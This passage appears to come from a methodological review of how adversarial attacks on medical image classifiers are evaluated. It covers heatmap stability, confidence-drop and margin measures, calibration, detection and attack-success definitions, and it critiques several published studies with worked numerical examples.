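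Their attack changes the image by at most 2/255 per pixel to lower the heatmap scores of the pixels that scored highest in the clean image. A penalty discourages any change in the model's prediction, and the attack keeps an altered image only if the prediction stays the same. It runs for up to 100 steps. The researchers ran it on 100 random images for each method.

The heatmaps often changed a great deal. For ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, the mean SSIM between clean and attacked heatmaps was 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.31 for a plain gradient map and 0.64 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. The attack did not change the model's answer on any of these images, although someone who saw only the heatmaps might think the model had been fooled.

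Repetto and colleagues also propose a score for whole regions. They blur each heatmap slightly, rescale its values to sum to 1, and measure how closely the two distributions agree, with 1 for identical heatmaps. The plain gradient map was the most stable method for those chest X-rays on this score, at 0.76, but had the lowest SSIM, so which method counts as robust depends on the score. The paper lists the plain gradient among the four stronger methods in one place and among the more vulnerable ones in another.

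Readers may also find a value of 0.76 more reassuring than they should. Without the blurring step, the opposite-corner heatmaps in the 2 by 2 example would score 0.65, even though their peaks are as far apart as possible.

AttnLRP, a method for vision transformers, was less fragile, keeping an SSIM of about 0.99 or higher on retinal scans with three of the four transformer models. This could mean that its explanations are stable, or that this particular attack is bad at changing them. Even stable explanations can be inaccurate, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would also have a perfect SSIM.

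According to Repetto and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can make a heatmap match almost any chosen picture without changing the prediction. In a hospital, someone could use this to make a model appear to rely on the lesion when it actually relies on irrelevant features. A heatmap from an image that an attacker has handled is therefore weak evidence, because the attacker may have chosen what the heatmap shows.

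### Changing the prediction but not the heatmap

The opposite also happens. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16, an image classifier, was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The probability for "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals.

The Grad-CAM paper presents it as a strength that the heatmap for the original class can still find the dog in an image that has fooled the network. For someone judging an attack, this is a reason for caution, because that heatmap doesn't show that the network's decision has completely changed.

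This happens because step 1 of the Grad-CAM calculation uses the raw score for one class, whereas the probability depends on the scores for all of them. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ means that the airliner's raw score was about 46 points above the boxer's. An attack could create most of that gap by raising the airliner's score while leaving the evidence for the dog almost unchanged. A medical attack can likewise add false evidence for "normal" while the heatmap for pneumonia still highlights the diseased lung.

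If the clean image's pneumonia score was just above the decision threshold, a tiny fall in the score can also flip the prediction. The evidence has barely changed in that case, so the heatmap is unlikely to change much.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested both directions on two sets of chest X-rays. They proposed a measure called prediction–saliency correlation, which is high when the heatmap and the prediction change together. Popular saliency methods scored low on this measure. Experts who tried to identify the altered X-rays were correct less than 44.8% of the time, so these mismatches can occur with changes that are hard to see.

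### Checking a method with random weights

Before comparing heatmaps, an evaluator should check that the explanation method responds to the model. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests for this. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input. This erased what the network had learned, so its heatmaps should change. In the label test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has not learned the real relationship between images and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

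| Method | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | how much each pixel affects the class score | changes |
| SmoothGrad | average gradient over noisy copies of the image | changes |
| Grad-CAM | weighted sum of feature maps | changes |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient × input | gradients combined with the pixel values | signs change, but the picture still looks like the image |
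| Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM | gradients with the negative parts removed, alone or combined with Grad-CAM | hardly changes |

Guided Backprop's heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and uses no trained model. When an attack is hard to see, the clean and altered images have nearly the same edges, so a method like this will give nearly the same heatmap for both, whatever the attack did to the prediction. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that the model still relied on the right part of the image.

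The results for Integrated Gradients depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs. When they ignored the signs, the rank correlation between the original and randomised heatmaps stayed high, and a bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the heatmap after they randomised several blocks of layers. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

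*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task, so one result doesn't settle whether a method is reliable. The researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed the test on these images, and its heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label. When an image contains only one object, heatmaps from trained and random networks may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight.

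Medical images show the same dependence. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) examined eight methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs and of pneumonia. In the study's 2020 preprint, five methods failed the weight test on the collapsed lungs, but only two failed it on pneumonia. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test on the model and images in question rather than rely on a method's general reputation.

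Arun and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps pointed to the abnormality and whether they stayed similar from one trained model to another. All eight methods failed at least one of their tests. They recommend locating abnormalities with a model trained to detect or outline them, instead of with a classifier's heatmap. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for bone and joint images. Five methods, including Grad-CAM, passed a sensitivity test, but no method met all four criteria.

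Passing the weight test shows only that a heatmap depends on the model. A deletion test checks whether the highlighted regions matter to the output. The evaluator covers the regions the heatmap highlights most strongly, records how far the class score falls, and repeats this with random regions of the same size. If the random regions lower the score just as much, the heatmap does not show what the model relies on.

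The result depends on how the evaluator covers a region. A black square on an X-ray is unlike anything in the training data and may change the model's output by itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that results also depend on the size of the regions and on whether the score is for the predicted class or the true one. On an attacked image, the two classes usually differ.

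### Comparing an attack with harmless noise

Even if a method passes these checks, its heatmaps may change with any disturbance of the image. The table shows Repetto and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on skin images, given as the mean SSIM between clean and disturbed heatmaps. One column covers the attack designed to move the heatmap, and the others cover ordinary image damage.

| Method | Attack on the heatmap | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
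|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| FinerCAM | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps from Grad-CAM and its two variants changed much more under attack than when the contrast fell. SmoothGrad's four figures are nearly the same. The paper describes SmoothGrad as the most robust of these methods against attack, and its SSIM of 0.62 is the highest value in the first column. But an evaluator who found an SSIM of 0.62 between two SmoothGrad heatmaps couldn't tell whether an attacker or a scanner setting had caused the difference.

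Part of the change in SmoothGrad's heatmaps may come from the method itself. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image, so two runs on the same clean image can give different heatmaps. Running the method twice on each clean image, or using the same random numbers in every run, helps separate this variation from changes caused by the image.

The comparison in the table is rough. The attack results come from 100 images and the others from the whole test set. The disturbances also differ in size, and two of them made the model much less accurate. Accuracy was 91% on clean images and 90% with lower contrast, but 77% after JPEG compression and 73% with speckle noise. A fairer test uses control noise, which changes the pixels by the same amount as the attack but isn't designed to fool the model, like the shuffled perturbations of Bortsova and colleagues.

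Suppose the average rank correlation between clean and attacked heatmaps is 0.60. If control noise gives 0.62, the method is responding to noise in general, and we can learn little about the attack from the shift. If control noise gives 0.95, the attack has affected something in the model that ordinary noise of that size does not.

The evaluator can then divide the attacked images into those where the decision changed and those where it didn't. If the heatmaps shifted equally in both groups, the shift can't explain why the attack succeeded on some images and failed on others. If they shifted much more where the decision changed, and the evaluator drew them for the same class throughout, the shift is at least associated with the model's failures. Showing that the model failed because of the highlighted regions would take another experiment, in which the evaluator restores the original pixels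 in those regions alone, separately restores an equal area elsewhere, and compares how often the correct answer returns.

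## Measuring the drop in confidence

Researchers usually report how far an attack moved the model's output as a drop in confidence. Even a reliable heatmap doesn't show this. The size of the drop depends on the attack, the class whose confidence is measured, and how the model converts its raw scores into probabilities.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. If each image belongs to exactly one class, the model usually converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

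probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so X-ray models often apply a sigmoid to each logit separately:

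probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A sigmoid converts a logit of 0 to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to 0.88 and a logit of 4 to 0.98. When each label has its own sigmoid, the probabilities don't have to sum to 1, so an attack can lower the score for a collapsed lung without raising any other score. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering one class's probability raises the combined probability of the others by the same amount. With only two classes, softmax gives the same result as a sigmoid applied to the difference between the two logits.

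Taking the log-odds of a probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), reverses the sigmoid. The result is the logit in a sigmoid model and the difference between the two logits in a two-class softmax model.

### Four ways to measure the drop

Suppose an attack on a skin image changes the model's answer from melanoma to mole.

| Class | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
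| Melanoma | 5 | 3 | 0.947 | 0.265 |
| Mole | 2 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.721 |
| Benign keratosis | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

An evaluator could describe what happened to melanoma in four ways:

- The absolute drop is the ordinary confidence drop, 0.947 − 0.265, or 0.68.
- The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the starting probability, or 72%.
- The change in logit is the fall in the log-odds, from 2.87 to −1.02, or 3.89. Some papers use the raw logit instead, which fell by 2. The two agree for a sigmoid model but not for softmax, where a raw logit means nothing without the others.
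- The change in margin is the fall in the gap between melanoma's logit and the highest other logit, from 3 to −1, or 4. A negative margin means that another class has won.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, define the margin of a clean image as the gap between the top class and the runner-up, so it is never negative. If an evaluator recalculated that gap after the attack using the new top class, the margin could fall from 3 to 1, for example, and the changed prediction would look like only a loss of confidence.

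In *Analysis and Optimization of Adversarial Attack Techniques*, a paper from a Korean conference, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called Confidence Margin Drop for models with two classes. It is the highest logit before the attack minus the highest logit after it, whichever class each belongs to, so it doesn't measure a change in margin, despite its name. If the logits go from 8 and −8 to −8 and 8, the model has completely reversed its answer, but the measure is 0. If they go from 20 and 4 to 4 and −12, the measure is 16, although both probabilities stay the same because the gap between the logits does.

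Yi and colleagues ran four attacks on 100 brain MRI scans. FGSM had the largest Confidence Margin Drop, at 15.99, but changed the model's answer for only 69% of the scans. An attack that alters a few chosen pixels had a smaller drop, 14.20, but a success rate of 89%. Yi and colleagues conclude that all four attacks reduced the model's confidence. By their definition of the drop, however, the results show only that the highest logit fell, not how much probability the original class lost.

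### Keeping the class fixed

Software often displays a prediction with its confidence, such as "pneumonia, 99%". If an attack lowers the pneumonia score from 0.99 to 0.01 and raises the score for normal to 0.99, the display changes to "normal, 99%". The confidence drop for pneumonia is 0.98, but the displayed confidence is still 99%.

A strong attack can raise the displayed confidence. Kalita and Singh used PGD to attack 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. They tested whether the top-class confidence could separate clean images from attacked ones. The AUC was 0.37 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255. At the larger budget, a randomly chosen attacked image would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time.

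Researchers normally measure the drop in confidence for the class the model predicted on the clean image. Some use the true label instead, which gives the same result unless the model misclassified the clean image.

Even when a model has a single output, the original class can differ from image to image. Suppose an attack lowers the pneumonia score of every diseased X-ray from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises that of every healthy one from 0.1 to 0.8. With equal numbers of each, the average pneumonia score is 0.5 before and after the attack, so the average drop is 0. For healthy X-rays, the evaluator should use the score for normal, which is 1 minus the pneumonia score. The drop is then 0.7 for every image.

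### Equal drops and unequal changes

The same absolute drop can reflect very different changes inside the model.

| Score before | Score after | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 4.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 9% | 2.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 15% | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 2.40 |

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, so a drop from 0.99 to 0.90 cuts the odds by a factor of 11. A drop from 0.60 to 0.51 cuts them by a factor of only about 1.4. The first row has the smallest absolute drop but the largest change in logit.

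Many networks give scores so close to 1 that a large drop in log-odds barely changes the probability. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that the median top-class probability of one CIFAR-10 network was above 0.99999, with all the other classes sharing less than a millionth. That corresponds to log-odds of about 14. An attack that cut the log-odds to 5 would remove most of the top class's lead but lower its probability by only 0.007. Software may also round such a probability to exactly 1, which makes the log-odds infinite, so saving the logits is safer.

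The absolute drop is best for describing what a clinician would see on the screen, while the change in logit or margin is best for describing how strongly the attack affected the model. Relative drops can exaggerate changes to very low scores, as in the last row.

As with SSIM, the mean drop over a test set can hide a few very large drops, so a paper should also report their spread.

### Calibration and temperature

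Drops are also hard to compare between models because a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing in each. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If one bin has 60 images with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the only other bin has 40 images with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.75, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

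Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce this error. It divides every logit by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax or sigmoid. Researchers choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit the true labels on a separate set of images. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The predicted class doesn't change, because the classes stay in the same order. However, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that calibrating several models separately and then averaging their probabilities can change the combined prediction.

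The next table shows an attack that narrows the gap between two logits from 4 to 2. Only the temperature differs between rows.

| Temperature | Confidence before | Confidence after | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.935 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.10 |
| 1.35 | 0.951 | 0.815 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.15 |

The model predicts the same class in every row, before and after the attack. A reader who saw only the drops might think the model in the first row was robust and the one in the last row vulnerable. There is also no simple correction, because the drop doesn't keep rising with temperature and is back down to 0.11 at a temperature of 4.

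The change in margin also depends on temperature, falling from 2 at a temperature of 1 to 1 at a temperature of 2. Kalita and Singh left logit changes out of their consistency score partly for this reason. The attack removed half of the margin in every row, so the share removed is a better basis for comparing models, although it becomes unstable when the clean margin is close to zero.

Temperatures like these occur in medical work. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) studied cervical cell images and found that two transformer models needed a temperature of about 0.25, the lowest the researchers allowed, while a third model averaged 0.40. All three had been underconfident, whereas large networks trained on everyday photographs are typically overconfident. Scaling left the three models' accuracy unchanged to four decimal places. *Rethinking Uncertainty in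 Segmentation* (2026) found mild overconfidence in models that outline regions pixel by pixel, with temperatures of 1.19 and 1.35.

Calibrating two models before comparing their confidence drops should help, but the calibration may not hold on new images. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and fitted temperatures of 0.75 to 0.82 on 202 images. They then applied the same temperatures to X-rays from another hospital system. ECE hardly changed, but the average confidence of wrong answers rose for both networks and both findings. For one network's errors about fluid around the lung, that confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.76.

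Temperature scaling can't fix a confidence score that contains almost no information. Some models that accept images and text state their confidence in their written answers. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), the confidence that Google's MedGemma stated for patches of bowel tissue was nearly constant, whether its answers were right or wrong. The search for the best temperature stopped at 200, the highest value allowed. An attack could reverse such a model's answers while its stated confidence stayed almost the same.

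### Confidence on attacked images

An attack can also undo calibration. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin on medical images with random noise, then compared this baseline with the gap on test images. For its smallest vision transformer, on the eight of 11 image sets whose training and test images were alike, the two gaps differed by 0.11 on average when the test images also had random noise, and by 0.32 when PGD had altered them. A score of 0.6 on an attacked image therefore can't be interpreted as a 60% chance of being right, even if the model was well calibrated on clean images.

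As Fillioux and colleagues point out, a model can keep giving the right answer while its confidence becomes far too high or too low. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) introduces four attacks that cause this deliberately. The first lowers the confidence as far as possible without changing the predicted class, and the second raises it. The third lowers it for correct answers and raises it for wrong ones, and the fourth moves it to a random value.

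The third attack does the most damage to calibration. In the worst case, every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every correct one has the lowest confidence that keeps the prediction unchanged. For a model with accuracy q and K classes, the ECE then reaches 1 − q/K, which is 0.55 with 90% accuracy and two classes. The accuracy is still 90% because the attack doesn't change any predictions, but the model is now more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

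Obadinma and colleagues tested these attacks on everyday photographs and traffic signs, where they caused severe miscalibration without reducing accuracy. An average confidence drop could miss much of the damage from the third attack, because it lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, and these changes partly cancel out. Averaging separately over correctly and incorrectly classified images would show both changes.

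### Where confidence drop is useful

Confidence drop and the margin can distinguish an attack that barely affected the model's output from one that nearly changed its decision. A count of changed decisions includes neither. If one attack cuts the margin from 6 to 5 and another cuts it from 6 to 0.5, the decision stays the same in both cases, but the second attack might succeed with a slightly larger budget.

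Kalita and Singh proved that the predicted class can't change unless the logits move by at least the clean margin divided by √2. This movement is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the logits. The most efficient way to change the class is to lower the top logit and raise the runner-up by equal amounts. In the skin example, the clean margin was 3, so the logits had to move by at least 2.1. The attack lowered the melanoma logit by 2 and raised the mole logit by 2, a movement of 2.8, which was enough.

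The score can also show how robust a successful attack is. In *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, Wang, Wildgruber and Wang (2024) added random noise to images of diseased patients until the model classified them as healthy, then undid as many of the pixel changes as they could while keeping the wrong classification. The final attacks changed an average of 30 pixels in chest X-rays, 18 in skin images and 11 in retinal photographs, out of 50,176 in each image. As the number of altered pixels fell, the disease score rose towards 0.5, the point at which the model would again classify the image as diseased. An attack that leaves the score at 0.49 may fail after rounding or compression, whereas one that leaves it at 0.05 can withstand a larger rise in the score.

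If doctors see the confidence score, a drop may affect their decisions even when the model's diagnosis stays the same. Obadinma and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on an AI system when its confidence was high. A doctor who would accept "pneumonia, 97%" might question "pneumonia, 58%".

Some hospitals might use a model's confidence scores to decide which scans a radiologist reads first. If an attack lowers an X-ray's score from 0.97 to 0.70, the model still classifies it as pneumonia at a threshold of 0.5. But if 40 other scans waiting that day score between 0.70 and 0.97, the patient moves back 40 places in the queue. The number of places lost is more informative here than the drop in confidence, and rescaling all the scores with the same temperature doesn't change it.

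Some systems send low-confidence cases to a person for review. An attack that lowers confidence in correct answers would give reviewers more work. An attack that raises confidence in wrong answers would keep those cases from reaching them. Kalita and Singh found that top-class confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.92 on clean images for their 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The AUC was 0.32 on a mixture of clean images and images attacked with a budget of 2/255, which means that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. A reviewer who checked only the least confident cases would therefore miss many of the wrong answers.

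Changes in confidence can also help detect attacks. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska added faint random noise to X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs and recorded how far each image's confidence score moved. The noise barely affected the scores of clean images, but it disrupted the adversarial perturbations, so the scores of attacked images tended to move back towards the original class. They flagged any image whose score moved by more than twice the standard deviation for clean images. Across four attacks and three models, this caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The method compares an image with a noisy copy of itself, so a hospital could use it without the untouched original.

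An attacker who knows about such a detector can try to avoid it. Kalita and Singh tested a related detector that applies six mild changes to the image, such as blur and a slight rotation. They included attacks designed to also keep the prediction stable under those changes. At a budget of 4/255, ordinary PGD changed 98% of predictions, and the detector separated clean from attacked images with an AUC of 0.81. With moderate weight on stability, the attack changed 70% of predictions and the AUC fell to 0.67. With heavy weight, the AUC fell to 0.09, but the attack changed only 6% of predictions.

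## Deciding whether the attack succeeded

A fall in confidence does its clearest harm when it changes what the system reports. Whether an attack has achieved that depends on choices that researchers should make in this order:

1. State the attacker's goal.
2. Fix the decision threshold.
3. Keep only the images that the model reads correctly before the attack.
4. Apply the attack.
5. Count the images whose decision changed as the attacker wanted.

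The attack success rate is the count from step 5 divided by the number of images kept in step 3.

### The attacker's goal

A clinic that bills for unnecessary treatment would want the model to report disease in healthy patients, while a patient hiding a condition from an insurer would want the model to miss it. Each goal needs its own success rate, because a model may resist one attack much better than the other. Zhou and colleagues' overall success rate of 69.1% combines edits that hid cancers with edits that added them.

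A single success rate leaves out more when the model has many classes. If an attack changes the prediction from melanoma to another skin cancer, the patient will probably still have a biopsy, but if it changes the prediction to a harmless mole, the patient may go home. An untargeted success rate counts both errors equally. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many studies of transfer between models count any wrong answer, because targeted attacks transfer far less often, and never examine which wrong classes the models predicted. A table of predicted classes before and after the attack would show which errors occurred.

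Bortsova and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published study of the robustness of medical image systems that defined an explicit threat model. In their own threat model, the attacker wants any wrong answer and can make only subtle changes to the image.

### The decision threshold

At a threshold of 0.5, an attack that lowers a pneumonia score from 0.99 to 0.60 has failed, while one that lowers it from 0.52 to 0.48 has succeeded.

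A screening programme might set the threshold at 0.2 because it would rather recheck some healthy people than miss a sick one. The table shows the results for seven X-rays at both thresholds.

| X-ray | Score before | Score after | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 0.99 | 0.60 | no change | no change |
| B, diseased | 0.52 | 0.48 | changed | no change |
| C, diseased | 0.70 | 0.30 | changed | no change |
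| D, diseased | 0.60 | 0.10 | changed | changed |
| E, diseased | 0.35 | 0.15 | not eligible | changed |
| F, healthy | 0.10 | 0.30 | no change | changed |
| G, healthy | 0.30 | 0.55 | changed | not eligible |

The attack succeeds on four of six eligible images at a threshold of 0.5 and three of six at 0.2, but only X-ray D counts as a success at both. At 0.2, B and C stay on the list of suspected cases after the attack, while F becomes a false alarm. The threshold also changes which images are eligible, because before the attack the model missed the disease in E at 0.5 and raised a false alarm for G at 0.2.

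Researchers should choose the threshold on clean images that they don't use to test the attack, because choosing it afterwards would let them pick whichever value gave the most changed predictions. Pal and colleagues used 0.5 when their model looked for one disease. For 15 diseases, they set a separate threshold for each on validation images, choosing the one with the best F1 score, which balances missed findings against false ones. With 15 diseases, their attack succeeds only if the model no longer reports any of the patient's diseases. If a patient has three diseases and the model still reports one, the attack has failed. A new false finding doesn't count towards success.

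The attack itself also needs to know the threshold. Software that stops as soon as the score drops below 0.5 would leave many diseased images at 0.49, where a screening system with a threshold of 0.2 still reports disease. The evaluator would record failures that a few more steps might have turned into successes. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, avoided this in their tests of programs that spot manipulated faces. They gave the attack a margin measured from the threshold:

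margin = log-odds of the score − log-odds of the threshold

With a threshold of 0.2, a score of 0.30 has a margin of −0.85 − (−1.39), or 0.54. The attack is meant to push the margin below zero, where the system's decision changes.

### Which images count

Suppose a model reads 800 of 1,000 X-rays correctly, and an attack makes it misread 200 of those 800. The attack's success rate is 200 out of 800, or 25%. If the researchers instead count every wrong answer after the attack, they include the 200 X-rays the model had already misread, and the rate becomes 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. An attack that did nothing would have a 20% success rate by this count.

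*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) limits the success rate to initially correct images for this reason, to separate the effect of the attack from errors the model makes anyway. It also defines adversarial accuracy, the share of all images that the model still reads correctly after the attack. The measures are linked:

adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

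In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%.

Other researchers count every wrong answer, including those the model got wrong before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides by the whole test set and reports clean accuracy separately. The resulting rate is the total error a hospital would face, and a reader can estimate the attack's share from the clean accuracy. But the initial errors can distort later calculations. For example, the same paper divides the success rate of a transferred attack by that of a white-box attack. If a model misreads 20% of clean images and the two rates are 25% and 50%, the ratio is 0.5. Subtracting the initial errors leaves 5% and 30%, which gives a ratio of 0.17.

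Counting only the images that a model classified correctly before the attack also has a drawback. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) notes that the eligible set can differ between models that receive the same images. A weak model may classify only the easy images correctly, and those may also be the hardest to attack, so it could look more robust than a better model. When comparing models, researchers can also report the success rate on the images that all the models classified correctly.

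Accuracy before and after an attack doesn't always determine the success rate. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, used PGD with a budget of 0.004 to attack three models that classify lesions as malignant or not. The last column shows the success rates consistent with their figures.

| Scans | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Possible success rate |
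|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 75.4% | 25.6% | 66% to 99% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 23.9% | 69% to almost 100% |
| Brain MRI | 92.4% | 7.65% | 92% to almost 100% |

The lower figure assumes that every image the model misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified. The higher one assumes that the attack also corrected nearly all of those errors. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because the two accuracies in each row add up to about 100%, as they would if the attack had reversed almost every answer. That could happen if the software pushed each image away from the model's own answer instead of the true label. Confirming which figure is right would require an image-by-image count.

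### Control noise and AUC

Even among eligible images, some decisions may change because the perturbation damaged the image, not because of how the attack arranged the changes. Control noise can separate these two causes, as it can for heatmaps. Earlier medical studies used standard random noise. Bortsova and colleagues instead shuffled the perturbations, which keeps exactly the same set of changes and therefore the same mean squared error, PSNR and L2 norm.

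The effect was measured with AUC, the chance that a diseased image scores higher than a healthy one. AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of diseased images a model correctly flags against the share of healthy images it wrongly flags, at every threshold. If two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the diseased image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC below 0.5 means healthy images tend to score higher than diseased ones.

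The table gives the AUC at the largest budget they tried, 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Images | Clean | FGSM | Shuffled FGSM | PGD | Shuffled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Tissue patches | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

On tissue images, shuffled noise had no effect, so the whole fall from 0.87 to 0.33 came from how the attack arranged the changes. On retinal photographs, shuffled FGSM noise lowered the AUC by 0.13, about a quarter of the total fall of 0.53. Without this control, the whole fall would have been attributed to the attack. Shuffled PGD noise had a much smaller effect, probably because PGD adds less noise overall. At the study's main budget of 0.02, shuffled noise lowered the retinal AUC by only 0.01.

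AUC is useful when nobody knows which threshold a hospital will use, but it can't replace the success rate. If an attack halves all four scores in the example above, they become 0.45, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10. Their order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.75, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model now misses both diseased patients.

An evaluator can apply the same shuffled-noise control to the success rate. If an attack changes the decision on 40 of 100 eligible images and shuffled noise changes it on 15, ordinary damage from noise could account for a good part of the attack's success. Repeating the shuffle several times for each image makes the comparison more reliable, because one random arrangement may do unusual harm. If the attack alters only the lesion, the shuffle should stay inside the lesion too, because moving noise into the background would also change which part of the image is altered.

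### Testing a flat success curve

Initial errors may also explain a surprising result that Curl and colleagues published in April 2026. Their 3,500 combinations covered four medical datasets, seven models, seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Attack success was nearly uncorrelated with SSIM (−0.11) and barely depended on the budget. For convolutional networks, black-box success rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the budget grew 16-fold, from a faint change to an obvious one. They conclude that attack success has little to do with the size or visibility of the perturbation.

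*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for studies of this kind, recommends plotting attack success against the perturbation budget and checking that success rises as the budget grows. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the attack should succeed at least as often. A flat curve is expected when success is already close to 100%, as it was for the vision transformers under white-box attack (99.5% to 100%), but black-box success on the convolutional networks had room to rise by more than 20 percentage points.

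The paper counts any wrong answer after perturbation as a successful attack, although the ImageNet-trained models had never learned the medical classes. The same checklist includes clean accuracy, which the paper doesn't report.

Many of the "successes" were therefore probably errors that the models would have made on the clean images. A model that guesses evenly among the nine tissue classes in one of the datasets would be wrong 89% of the time. It would be wrong 86% of the time with seven kinds of skin lesion and 80% of the time with five retinal classes. The next table shows what the published rates would mean for convolutional networks with different clean accuracies, if the images they misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified.

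| Clean accuracy | True success at 2/255 | True success at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.5% | 79.0% |
| 90% | 73% | 77% |
| 50% | 51% | 58% |
| 25% | 2% | 16% |

In the last row, the attack's success rate rises eightfold as the budget grows, but the published curve looks flat because 75 percentage points of it are errors the model made before the attack.

Six of the seven attacks had nearly the same average black-box rate, between 80.5% and 81.4%, although researchers had designed some of them specifically to transfer better. This also fits the explanation, because many errors common to every test would produce such similar rates.

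However, initial errors can't explain all the successes. They are the same in the white-box and black-box settings, but the convolutional networks' white-box rates were between 93.1% and 94.1%, well above their black-box rates on the same images. The white-box attacks must therefore have changed many answers. The chest X-ray results are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give a threshold for the 14 findings or specify how many must be wrong for an image to count as a success. If one is enough, a model without medical training would get almost every clean X-ray wrong. That could explain the vision transformers' rate of 100%, but not the convolutional networks' black-box rate of 52.8%.

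The simplest check is to run the whole experiment with a budget of 0. If the "success rate" is then close to 75%, initial errors explain the flat curve. Curl and colleagues say they have released their code and data, so others could run this check.

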